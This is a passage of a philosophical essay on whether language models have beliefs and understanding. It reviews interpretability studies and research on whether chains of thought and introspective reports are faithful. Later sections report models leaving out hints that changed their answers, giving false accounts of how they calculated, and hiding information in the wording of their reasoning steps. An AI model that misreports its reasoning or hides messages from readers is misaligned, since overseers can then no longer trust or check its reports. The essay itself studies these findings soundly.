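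We can also reason from our own case. I know that I think, and I can suppose that others who act as I do have similar thoughts. Philosophers have long objected that a single case is weak evidence about billions of people. It is even weaker evidence about a machine whose construction and past differ from mine.

A model's training on human talk is a more damaging difference. When two witnesses give the same description of a burglar, their agreement is much weaker evidence if one has read the other's statement. A language model has read an enormous number of statements by people about what they think and feel, so its claim to be puzzled is weak evidence that it is, just as its claim to be in pain would be. We have less reason to believe words that a model's training would have produced whether or not they were true. Shevlin distinguishes this argument from the argument that a model only predicts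 tokens.

Children also learn words like "puzzled" from other people, but they do so while looking for lost toys and failing to open jars. The objection that training explains a model's output is also much stronger against what models write about their own minds than against their success with new problems. A model may be able to imitate remarks about being puzzled just by reading many of them, but it is not obvious that reading many proofs is enough to find a new one.

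The parity argument therefore gives us a good reason not to treat a system's hidden workings as evidence against thought. But when a chatbot and a neighbour say the same things, the argument does not justify equal confidence that both are thinking.

### Provisional belief

Grzankowski and colleagues would provisionally ascribe belief and desire to language models, because on some accounts these need only suitable inner states. They would withdraw the ascription if they found good reason to. Conscious experience may need much more, such as emotional sensitivity, self-awareness and a way of combining many kinds of information. These traits are hard to establish even in animals.

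One argument for taking everyday talk about chatbots' beliefs seriously is an analogy with plants. Biologists studying what plants are had to begin with the things people call plants. They could decide that kelp is not a plant, but a definition that excluded most other things called plants would have answered a different question. By the same reasoning, a theory of belief should explain why we so readily ascribe beliefs to language models, or why we are wrong to.

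One objection is that the undemanding accounts of belief may be false. If "the model believes it" only means that the model meets the conditions of some philosopher's theory, the claim may be true but uninteresting. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such a theory can be incomplete as an account of human belief and still describe a real, simpler kind of mental state that people and models might share. This reply is fair if we remember how simple the state is, because a user who hears that her chatbot "believes in her" will probably think it has more than an inner state with certain effects.

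Shevlin suggests that belief may come in degrees and vary along several dimensions. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but may not work out what would follow from this. Their conviction has only some features of belief. A chatbot told that a shop closes at six may plan an afternoon around this but lose the information when the conversation ends, and it need not care whether the information is true. A chess computer's belief-like states are narrower than either, because they concern only the game.

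Grzankowski criticised the inference from good behaviour to intelligence in 2024 and helped to defend provisional belief in 2025. These positions are compatible, because an assumption can be a reasonable starting point even if it has not been established. But the account of belief that he and his colleagues offer as an example refers to inner states, so anyone who accepts it and says that a chatbot believes something is making a claim about the chatbot's inner states.

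### What each side would accept as evidence

For Dennett, the best evidence that a model has beliefs is that we can predict what it will do in new situations better by assuming it has them than by assuming, for example, that it copies the most similar text. Repeated failures of these predictions would be evidence that it lacks beliefs. Davidson would also want to see the model respond to things he could see himself, and to know how it had learned its words. Lewis would consider all of this, along with the physical facts about the model's internal workings.

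Grzankowski would want researchers to find inner states that stand for something and affect the model's answers because of what they stand for. In the story about the photograph, they might look for a state that represents where Alice *thinks* it is. If altering that state made the model say that she would look somewhere else, he would have the kind of evidence he wants. If they found that the model always picked the folder mentioned first, he would deny that it was thinking about Alice's beliefs. Dennett would probably agree, since the model would get the answer wrong when a story mentioned the folders in a different order.

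Dennett and Grzankowski would disagree about a model that answered every such story correctly, however researchers varied it, if a thorough search found no state in it that stood for Alice's belief. Dennett thought that people probably have roughly one internal state for each belief, but he did not think having beliefs depended on this. He could still say that the model knew what Alice believed, while Grzankowski would have no reason to think it was more than a very good mimic.

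## What has been found inside language models

A researcher who claims that some state inside a model stands for Alice's belief about the photograph has to show that the state carries information about that belief, that the model uses the information, and that the state can be wrong. There is a test for each. Researchers have often run these tests on grammatical number, meaning whether a word is singular or plural, which is an easier example to follow.

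### Reading, erasing and correcting a state

In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun, "keys". A network that consistently gives "goes" a higher probability than "go" in such sentences must somehow keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal state that carries this information in BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words hidden anywhere in a sentence.

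They first trained a *probe*, a small separate program that tries to read a word's number from BERT's activity. For every word, each of BERT's twelve layers produces a list of 768 numbers. If *h* is one of these lists, the probe calculates

P(singular) = σ(θ · h + b).

Here θ is a list of 768 weights, the dot is the same multiply-and-add operation as in attention, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, BERT's activity carries information about grammatical number. For nouns and visible verbs, the probe distinguished singular from plural almost perfectly at every layer. For a hidden verb, it could not do so at first, because BERT receives only a blank in its place, but by the middle layers it was almost always right. BERT had evidently brought the information over from other words.

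A probe can also read information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it. A powerful probe may also work out the information itself instead of finding it in the model. Lasri and colleagues cite a proof that, under a weak assumption, the model's activity contains as much information as the original sentence, so a clever enough probe could extract nearly anything that a reader could work out from the sentence.

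To find out whether BERT uses the information, they erased it. The probe's weights define a direction, and this formula removes whatever part of *h* lies along it:

h′ = h − ((θ · h) / (θ · θ)) θ.

If a layer produced only two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), and the probe's weights were (0.6, 0.8), the probe's reading before the constant is added would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from *h* would leave (0.8, −0.6), which gives a reading of 0. The researchers then trained a new probe on what remained, erased what it found, and repeated this until no probe of this kind could detect grammatical number. BERT became worse at choosing the verb.

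BERT encodes grammatical number along different directions for nouns and verbs, and removing the verbs' direction from a noun did no harm, so the earlier harm was not just general damage. Erasing number from the noun mattered only up to the eighth layer, and erasing it from the blank mattered only after the ninth, which shows roughly where the information travelled. Accuracy fell by only about 10 per cent when the researchers stopped the blank from attending directly to the noun, but by up to 40 per cent when they stopped every word from attending to it. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb by way of other words.

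Researchers look at a model's mistakes to find out whether a state can be wrong. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. In sentences where the network went on to choose the wrong verb form, their probes had more trouble reading from its memory whether the subject was singular or plural, often from the subject onwards. They ran the test sentences again, adjusting the memory slightly just after the subject to move the probe's reading towards the correct answer, and let the network read on. It now chose the right verb form in 85.4 per cent of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1, and in 75.6 per cent of nonsense sentences with the same grammar, up from 70.7. For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", it had slightly preferred "suggest", but after the adjustment it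 preferred "suggests".

The improvement on ordinary sentences was three out of only 41. The improvement on nonsense sentences, 18 out of 369, is better evidence.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns experiments like these into general tests and adds two safeguards. The change should leave the model's other information intact, which researchers can check with further probes, and it should alter the model's behaviour as the hypothesis predicts. If researchers erase the subject's number after "the man with the children", the model should no longer clearly favour "is" over "are". If it strongly favours "was" instead, the researchers have disturbed something else.

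Not everyone thinks researchers need to test for error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success. For example, a chart that draws every rock at twice its size can still help ships avoid them all. This is a good reason not to expect every inaccurate state to cause a mistake in behaviour. But we can call the chart wrong only because its job is to show how big the rocks are, and a probe can't identify a state's job. Researchers need an account of functions to do that, such as the functions a state may acquire in training.

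### A board the network never saw

Grammatical number is a property of words, so a model could represent it without representing anything outside language. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network can learn about something that its training data never describes. The researchers used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, with one token for each square on which a player can place a disc. They did not tell it which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board.

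After the network was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained a probe, itself a small network, to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer it was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. On the same layer of an untrained network it was wrong 26.2 per cent of the time, so the probe's accuracy depended partly on what the network had learned in training. Finally, they altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour flipped, and the network began to predict moves that would be legal on the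 altered board. They had to repeat the change in one layer after another, because later layers partly undid it.

Simpler probes, like the one for BERT, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda and two colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Earlier researchers had looked for black and white discs, but the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Since the players alternate, the same internal state represents a black disc on one move and a white disc on the next. When the researchers looked for *mine*, *yours* and *empty* instead, simple probes worked, and they could control the network's moves by adding and subtracting the corresponding directions in its internal activations.

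Goldstein and Levinstein use the Othello network as their example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They say that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. That condition is too weak, because the pond carries information too. The Othello network does more than carry information, since changing its inner board also changes its moves.

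The inner board is less orderly than these results suggest. According to Millière and Buckner, later research found that the network relies on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, but which together usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that the network plans ahead by trying out future moves on its inner board. But its makers trained it to make legal moves, not to win, so planning would have been of little use.

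### A city, a state and a rhyme

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike the Othello network, this model processes language, and the company's customers were using it. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a substitute trained to give the same results using only a few features at a time, and traced which features influenced which. They then checked their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

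Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude continues with "Austin". Researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to activate features for saying "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", and with features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so Claude was apparently taking two steps and using a simple word association at the same time.

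Each step on its own may just recall a fact. Claude has learned that Dallas is in Texas, much as it has learned that "cat" follows "Curiosity killed the". The way the steps combine looks more like reasoning. The second step finds the capital of whatever place it is given, even when the researchers replace Texas with an empire unrelated to Dallas. This is still a very short chain of thought, and a database could do the same.

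In another experiment, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although Claude produces one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

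In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss whether Claude intends to end the line with "rabbit", in response to an argument by Iwan Williams. Williams grants that the model's internal states resemble intentions in some ways. They can concern words at least ten tokens ahead, and they seem to have the function of making those words appear. But he argues that an intention involves a commitment, and the rhyme the model doesn't choose continues to influence how it writes the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves a second option open. A walker who intends to cross a pass may still choose the path with a hut on it in case of snow.

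### Keeping track of what belongs to what

Most sentences mention several things, and a reader has to remember which goes with which. Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand. If it only added together its patterns for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand, the total would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France.

In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models use a kind of label to keep track of which things go together. If a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model adds one extra pattern to both Alice and France, and a different one to both Bob and Thailand. When someone asks where Alice lives, the model looks for the country with Alice's label. When the researchers swapped the labels, the model answered as if Alice lived in Thailand. The labels match each person with a country but contain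 no information about either.

This result bears on an old argument against explaining the mind by neural networks. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry, and that a neural network can explain this only if it serves as the hardware for an ordinary system of symbols. In that case, they argued, the symbols would explain how thinking works, and the network would explain no more about it than a computer's chips explain about a program.

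The evidence from behaviour is mixed. Millière and Buckner report that transformers trained on small artificial languages were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but failed almost completely at building deeper structures than they had seen in training. Later researchers traced part of this failure to quirks in the tests, and the models did much better once those quirks were removed. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, so that it had to work out each set of rules from a few examples. It followed new instructions as accurately as people and made similar mistakes. Critics replied that it still failed after trivial changes to the task.

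Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Millière (2025) also looked inside a transformer they had trained to keep track of variables. It was given short programs with lines such as *a* = 5, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*, and had to give the value of one variable. The network first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a rule of thumb that favoured early lines, and finally learned to follow the chain of lines from one variable to the next. This last method did not depend on which letters and numbers the program contained. According to Millière and Buckner, this kind of procedure distinguishes reasoning from association.

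Networks can learn to handle structure, at least in simple tasks, so the first half of the dilemma no longer looks like much of an obstacle. The second half was always a bigger problem for networks as a *theory* of the human mind than for the idea that a machine might think. If a trained network turned out to be hardware for a system of structured thoughts, it would still contain structured thoughts. But a trained network may not be exactly hardware for a symbol system. Two symbols are either the same or different, whereas Feng and Steinhardt found that a model's labels can be close together or far apart, and that the model has more trouble telling close ones apart.

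Ordinary language models are also less consistent than the network that learned to follow variables. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that these models have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that what they have learned about the world can override it. For example, if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, it follows that penguins can fly. A model, like a person, may mistakenly reject this inference because penguins can't actually fly.

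### States with more than one use

A judgement usually has many uses. Someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can use this to plan a journey, answer a quiz question or correct a friend. BERT's internal state for whether a noun is singular or plural seems much more specialised.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on a shared workspace of verbalizable representations in language models. These are inner states that a model can put into words and that its different processes can draw on. The term "workspace" recalls a 1980s theory of consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compared the mind to a theatre where many specialists work in the dark and can all see whatever appears on a small lit stage.

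Researchers can test for a shared state in much the same way as for number. If Claude's internal state for Texas is in such a workspace, replacing it with the one for California should change the capital Claude names, what it says about the governor and coastline, and its answer when asked which US state it has in mind. An internal state that passed this test would be a better candidate for a judgement than one that affects a single kind of answer. Passing would not show that the model was conscious, or that its reports about itself were generally accurate.

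### Orbits without gravity

A network can make excellent predictions without representing what explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their next positions very accurately. The planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation,

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

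where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers reasoned that if the network had discovered this law, it should easily learn to state the forces from a few examples. They gave it some further training on forces, and it did badly. When they used another program to find a formula that fitted its answers, they got a complicated expression that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

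Kepler accurately described the orbits of the planets more than half a century before Newton published his law of gravitation, and no one doubts that Kepler was thinking. So failing to find that law is not a sign that a system doesn't think. But Kepler had one account that covered all the planets, whereas this network seems to have had a collection of tricks, each of which worked in some cases.

Vafa and colleagues also examined networks trained on Othello. After further training to report the whole board, the networks often reported a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found, because a probe can show that information about the board is in a network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network readily relies on when it learns something new. The second test seems more relevant to whether a network understands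 the game, or gravity, because understanding is supposed to help in new cases.

### From mechanisms to understanding and belief

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz propose a way of getting from such findings to claims about the mind in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They take understanding to be a matter of grasping connections, and distinguish three levels:

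| Level of understanding | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One state that connects the different ways in which a thing can appear | A feature in a Claude model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
| Of the state of the world | States that connect facts with one another and keep up with changes | The inner board of the Othello network |
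| Principled | One procedure that replaces many memorised facts | The circles in the network that learned modular addition |

Beckmann and Queloz add that models often run several mechanisms side by side. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, it reaches "Austin" both through "Texas" and directly from "Dallas". A person who has understood a method tends to stop relying on the facts she had memorised, but a model may keep using both. They conclude that models understand some things, though very differently from us.

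Their scheme has the advantage of allowing a model to understand one subject and not another. The orbit network seems to have had no principled understanding of gravity. But the lowest level is very easy to reach. A network that only sorts photographs may reach it by having a single state for dogs of every breed, yet most people wouldn't say that it understands anything about dogs. Understanding in the ordinary sense includes drawing the right conclusions, which begins at the second level at the earliest.

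In *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025), Chalmers wants researchers to find a model's attitudes to whole propositions, such as what it judges to be true and what it is trying to bring about. A feature for Texas shows that Texas is involved in what the model is doing, but not whether the model takes Dallas to be in Texas, doubts it or is writing a story in which Dallas is in another state. Ideally, researchers could keep a "thought log", a running list of the model's attitudes. Chalmers calls these *generalised* attitudes because they need not be exactly like human beliefs and desires.

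Present methods fall well short of this. A researcher using a probe has to know in advance what to look for, and the features that sparse autoencoders find mostly correspond to single concepts. The research on labels helps explain how a model combines concepts into something that could be true or false, but it does not reveal what attitude the model takes toward it. If a user asks a chatbot to speak as a medieval monk, the same combination of *sun*, *earth* and *goes round* might be active whether the model accepts the idea or only attributes it to the monk.

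Researchers have made the most progress with belief. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that a state must meet to count as something like a belief. It should usually be accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, take the same form whatever the subject, and guide what the model writes. Some early probes seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but probes of this kind did worse than chance when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negations of their training statements. A probe that had learned only that "Paris" goes with "France" would fail in this way, because it would also accept "Paris is not in France".

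Later results are better. Friedman and Duede report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction in large models that separates true statements from false ones across different subjects, and that changing a model's activity along this direction makes the model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse. Other researchers think there are two such directions, one that corresponds to truth in general and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not". This would explain the earlier failure, since someone who trains a probe only on sentences without "not" can't tell the two apart.

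### What the methods miss

A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting a property that usually accompanies it, and probes for other properties face the same objection. Nearly every statement that researchers label true is also one that experts believe or that sounds reasonable, so a probe that detects any of these properties would do about as well in most tests. Friedman and Duede mention the Othello network as a warning, because researchers who looked for black and white got a very different result from those who looked for *mine* and *yours*. Interventions reduce this problem but don't remove it. If changing a state makes a model treat a statement as false, the state might still represent what experts believe, since a model that relied on experts would behave the same way. To distinguish truth from expert belief, researchers would need many statements on which experts are wrong,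 and these are hard to find.

Tracing has a different weakness, which is how much it leaves out. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the computation. The substitute model doesn't reproduce Claude's activity exactly, and the method doesn't explain why attention moves information from one word to another. The paper's examples also come from the cases where the method worked. They are good evidence that Claude sometimes takes an intermediate step or chooses a rhyme in advance, but we can't tell from them how often it does, or what it does when a user asks for a long proof.

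Friedman and Duede think that even a complete account of a model's inner states would not be enough to credit it with beliefs. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between believing something and *accepting* it for some purpose. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she is in court, and reason from this consistently, without believing it. Acceptance can be about almost anything, fit with other states and guide what a person says, so it could pass most of the tests for belief. The difference shows in other situations. If a friend asks the barrister whether to lend the client money, she may give an answer that doesn't assume his innocence. Similarly, researchers who want to know whether a model believes a statement should see whether the model still relies on it when the stakes change, or only while a role requires it.

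A defender of interpretability could answer that if the model treats a statement as true in one conversation and not in another, some difference in the text must have changed its inner states, and researchers could look for that change. This seems right, but they would first have to notice the difference in behaviour and know which conversations to compare.

Friedman and Duede draw on a similar debate about brains. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields, and biologists used to study their brains by applying signals to the whole fish. When biologists watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey affects only a small part of the field, while signals across the whole body usually come from other fish. They then applied more local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed. Similarly,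 researchers had seen that BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects before they studied grammatical number, and this gave them a reason to look for number inside it.

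## Whether a model's account of its own thinking can be believed

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that researchers need several hours to trace how a model handles a prompt of a few dozen words. If they ask the model how it reached its answer, it replies in a few seconds, and in some cases they can compare the reply with what they have found inside the model.

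### Adding 36 and 59

One such case comes from the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku that also traced its rhymes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time:

1. One path deals in rough sizes. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a total near 92.
2. The other deals only in last digits. Claude has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5.

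The two paths give the answer only when combined. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the rough total is off by less than 5, the nearest such number must be the right answer. Here the rough total is 92, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, but the paths the researchers traced don't include carrying the 1. The researchers think Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but developed its own way of adding without such examples.

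So we can't rely on Claude's reply to find out how it added, even though the reply is fluent and the answer is correct. But Claude may still have calculated. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses the same step for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one text, Claude had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which means adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the step for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude wrote 1998.

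Claude's reply is a good proof that 36 and 59 make 95, but it doesn't explain what happened inside Claude. Someone might still defend it as an answer to a different question. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often wants to see why the answer is right, and a pupil who simply remembers that seven eights are 56 may explain it by adding up eights.

### Text that explains and text that does the work

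Claude described carrying the 1 after it had already given the answer, so that description can't have helped it add. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may contribute to it. To produce each token, a model passes numbers through a fixed set of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can build on that result when it produces later tokens. When a model is working out whether 2,491 is prime, writing "47 × 53 = 2,491" may help it as written working helps a person. If the model needs that line to reach its answer, the line is arguably part of its thinking and not merely a description of it.

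Researchers can test whether a model needs its written steps by changing them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, put mistakes into them and reworded them. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. This suggests that the models sometimes did not need the text, but a model may also correct a mistake without writing the correction down.

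Looking inside the model can help tell these cases apart. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, Anthropic's researchers found internal features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. When it needed the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. And when a user suggested an answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

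A chain of thought can also be necessary but hard to interpret. Young cites research by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in the wording of their steps. A reader would then see an ordinary argument while the model used the hidden information.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if its steps are the ones that produced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested one part of this, whether models mention something that has changed their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions and added a hint pointing to one option. If a model switched to that option, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged this. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains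 of thought that left it out tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models changed their answers to match a hint 10,276 times. How often they acknowledged it depended on the kind of hint:

| What the model read | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
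|---|---|
| That it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| That a Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question that contained an answer key | 69.9% |
| That the automatic marking system expected this option | 77.7% |
| That someone had taken the answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged hints 69.7 per cent of the time, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently better. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. A different way of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent, so none of these figures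 should be quoted as *the* rate at which models are honest about their reasons. A model that is unsure of a question may also switch options by chance, and the test would then count it as failing to acknowledge a hint that had no effect.

Still, all 12 models fairly often failed to mention hints, and they were most likely to leave out those that appealed to their own past choices or to an expert. Omissions were more common in the final answers, which users see. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but nobody had asked the models what influenced them, and a short answer to an exam question doesn't usually include that.

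Hints are an artificial case, but models also write misleading chains of thought without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at ordinary questions, including pairs that make the same comparison with the names swapped. A model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue just as confidently for the opposite when the names are swapped. Facts about the rivers can't explain both answers. Models trained to reason were more faithful, but not entirely so.

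### Planting a thought

These results show that models often misdescribe their reasoning, but not that they can never report on what is going on inside them. To check such a report, a researcher has to know what is there, and one way to know is to put it there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models in three steps:

1. He recorded a model's activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern that stood for bread.
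2. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. In some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activity while it dealt with this question.

He counted a trial as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before it wrote the word "bread", and then named the right concept. If it had already written the word, it could have worked out what he had planted by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when he used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything.

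A planted pattern can affect what a model writes without the model reporting it. In one failed trial, the pattern for "ocean" was planted and the model replied that there was no injected thought, then wrote, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even when a model succeeds, it often adds colourful details about how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that these may be invented.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also planted the pattern for bread in the model's activity before that word, the model tended to accept it as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier inner states as well as on the text, but the intention it claimed was the researcher's doing.

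### Noticing that something is odd

Other researchers have since obtained similar results with open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected something in 53.9 per cent of its usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent, with no false alarms in 80 trials. But neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", whatever the researchers had planted. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while the right ones often came much later. When the researchers planted the concept only until the end of the question, Qwen detected something about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that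 something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar division inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to the disturbance and switch off others that make the model answer no, while largely separate parts of the network name the concept. The base model claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been planted. After further training, Gemma made no false claims but missed most planted thoughts. When the researchers removed its trained tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A chatbot's denial that it notices anything inside itself may therefore be partly a habit acquired in training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that signs of detection can appear in the probabilities a model gives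 to its possible answers, not only in the answer it writes.

The models may be detecting something that has little to do with their inner states as such. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they planted no thought and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as planted thoughts too. Given a choice between a change to the text, a change to their inner activity and no change, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose no change. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain these results.

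Lederman and Mahowald were cautious partly because, in one setting where Qwen was good at noticing planted thoughts, it also said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported planted thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of those reports.

Singh and colleagues also require that a model represent its own state *as* a state of itself, and not merely react to it. A simple rule that printed "my activity was altered" whenever the activity passed a certain level would often be right, but it would only be reacting, as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke. Their experiment with prompts is less decisive, because a model might be aware that its state is unusual without knowing why, just as a woman can be aware that she is dizzy without knowing whether wine or a fever is the cause. But a report that "something is odd" contains very little information,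 and it wouldn't help anyone find out how Claude added 36 and 59.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that leading models have privileged access to how they would behave, which other models can't match. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could predict its own behaviour simply by running through what it would do. People do this too. Someone wondering whether she would accept a job in Norway may imagine the offer and see how she reacts. She may get the right answer without learning what caused her reaction.

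### People who give the wrong reason

People are often wrong about the causes of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using common beliefs about what makes people choose things, without observing the process that led to the choice. Their explanations are right when those beliefs happen to fit.

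Claude's story about carrying the 1 looks like the same kind of mistake, and Lederman and Mahowald compare their models' guesses about apples with it. But Nisbett and Wilson's study doesn't show that people know nothing about their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers who draw sceptical conclusions from the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper may know which pair she prefers, and that she was comparing the knit, without knowing why the pair on the right appealed to her. If a man says he multiplied 14 by 6 in his head by doing ten sixes and then four sixes, we have good reason to believe him, though he can't tell us how his brain found that four sixes are 24.

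The shopper explains herself using what she knows about people, and since she is a person, her guesses will often be right. Claude explains how it adds using what people have written about how they add. Since it learned to add in a different way, there is much less reason to expect its guesses to be right.

### What is left of the model's word

A model's false account of its own reasoning is weak evidence that it doesn't think. The shopper was thinking when she chose her stockings, although she was wrong about why she chose them, and the lioness by the riverbed can't describe anything but still thinks in the minimal sense.

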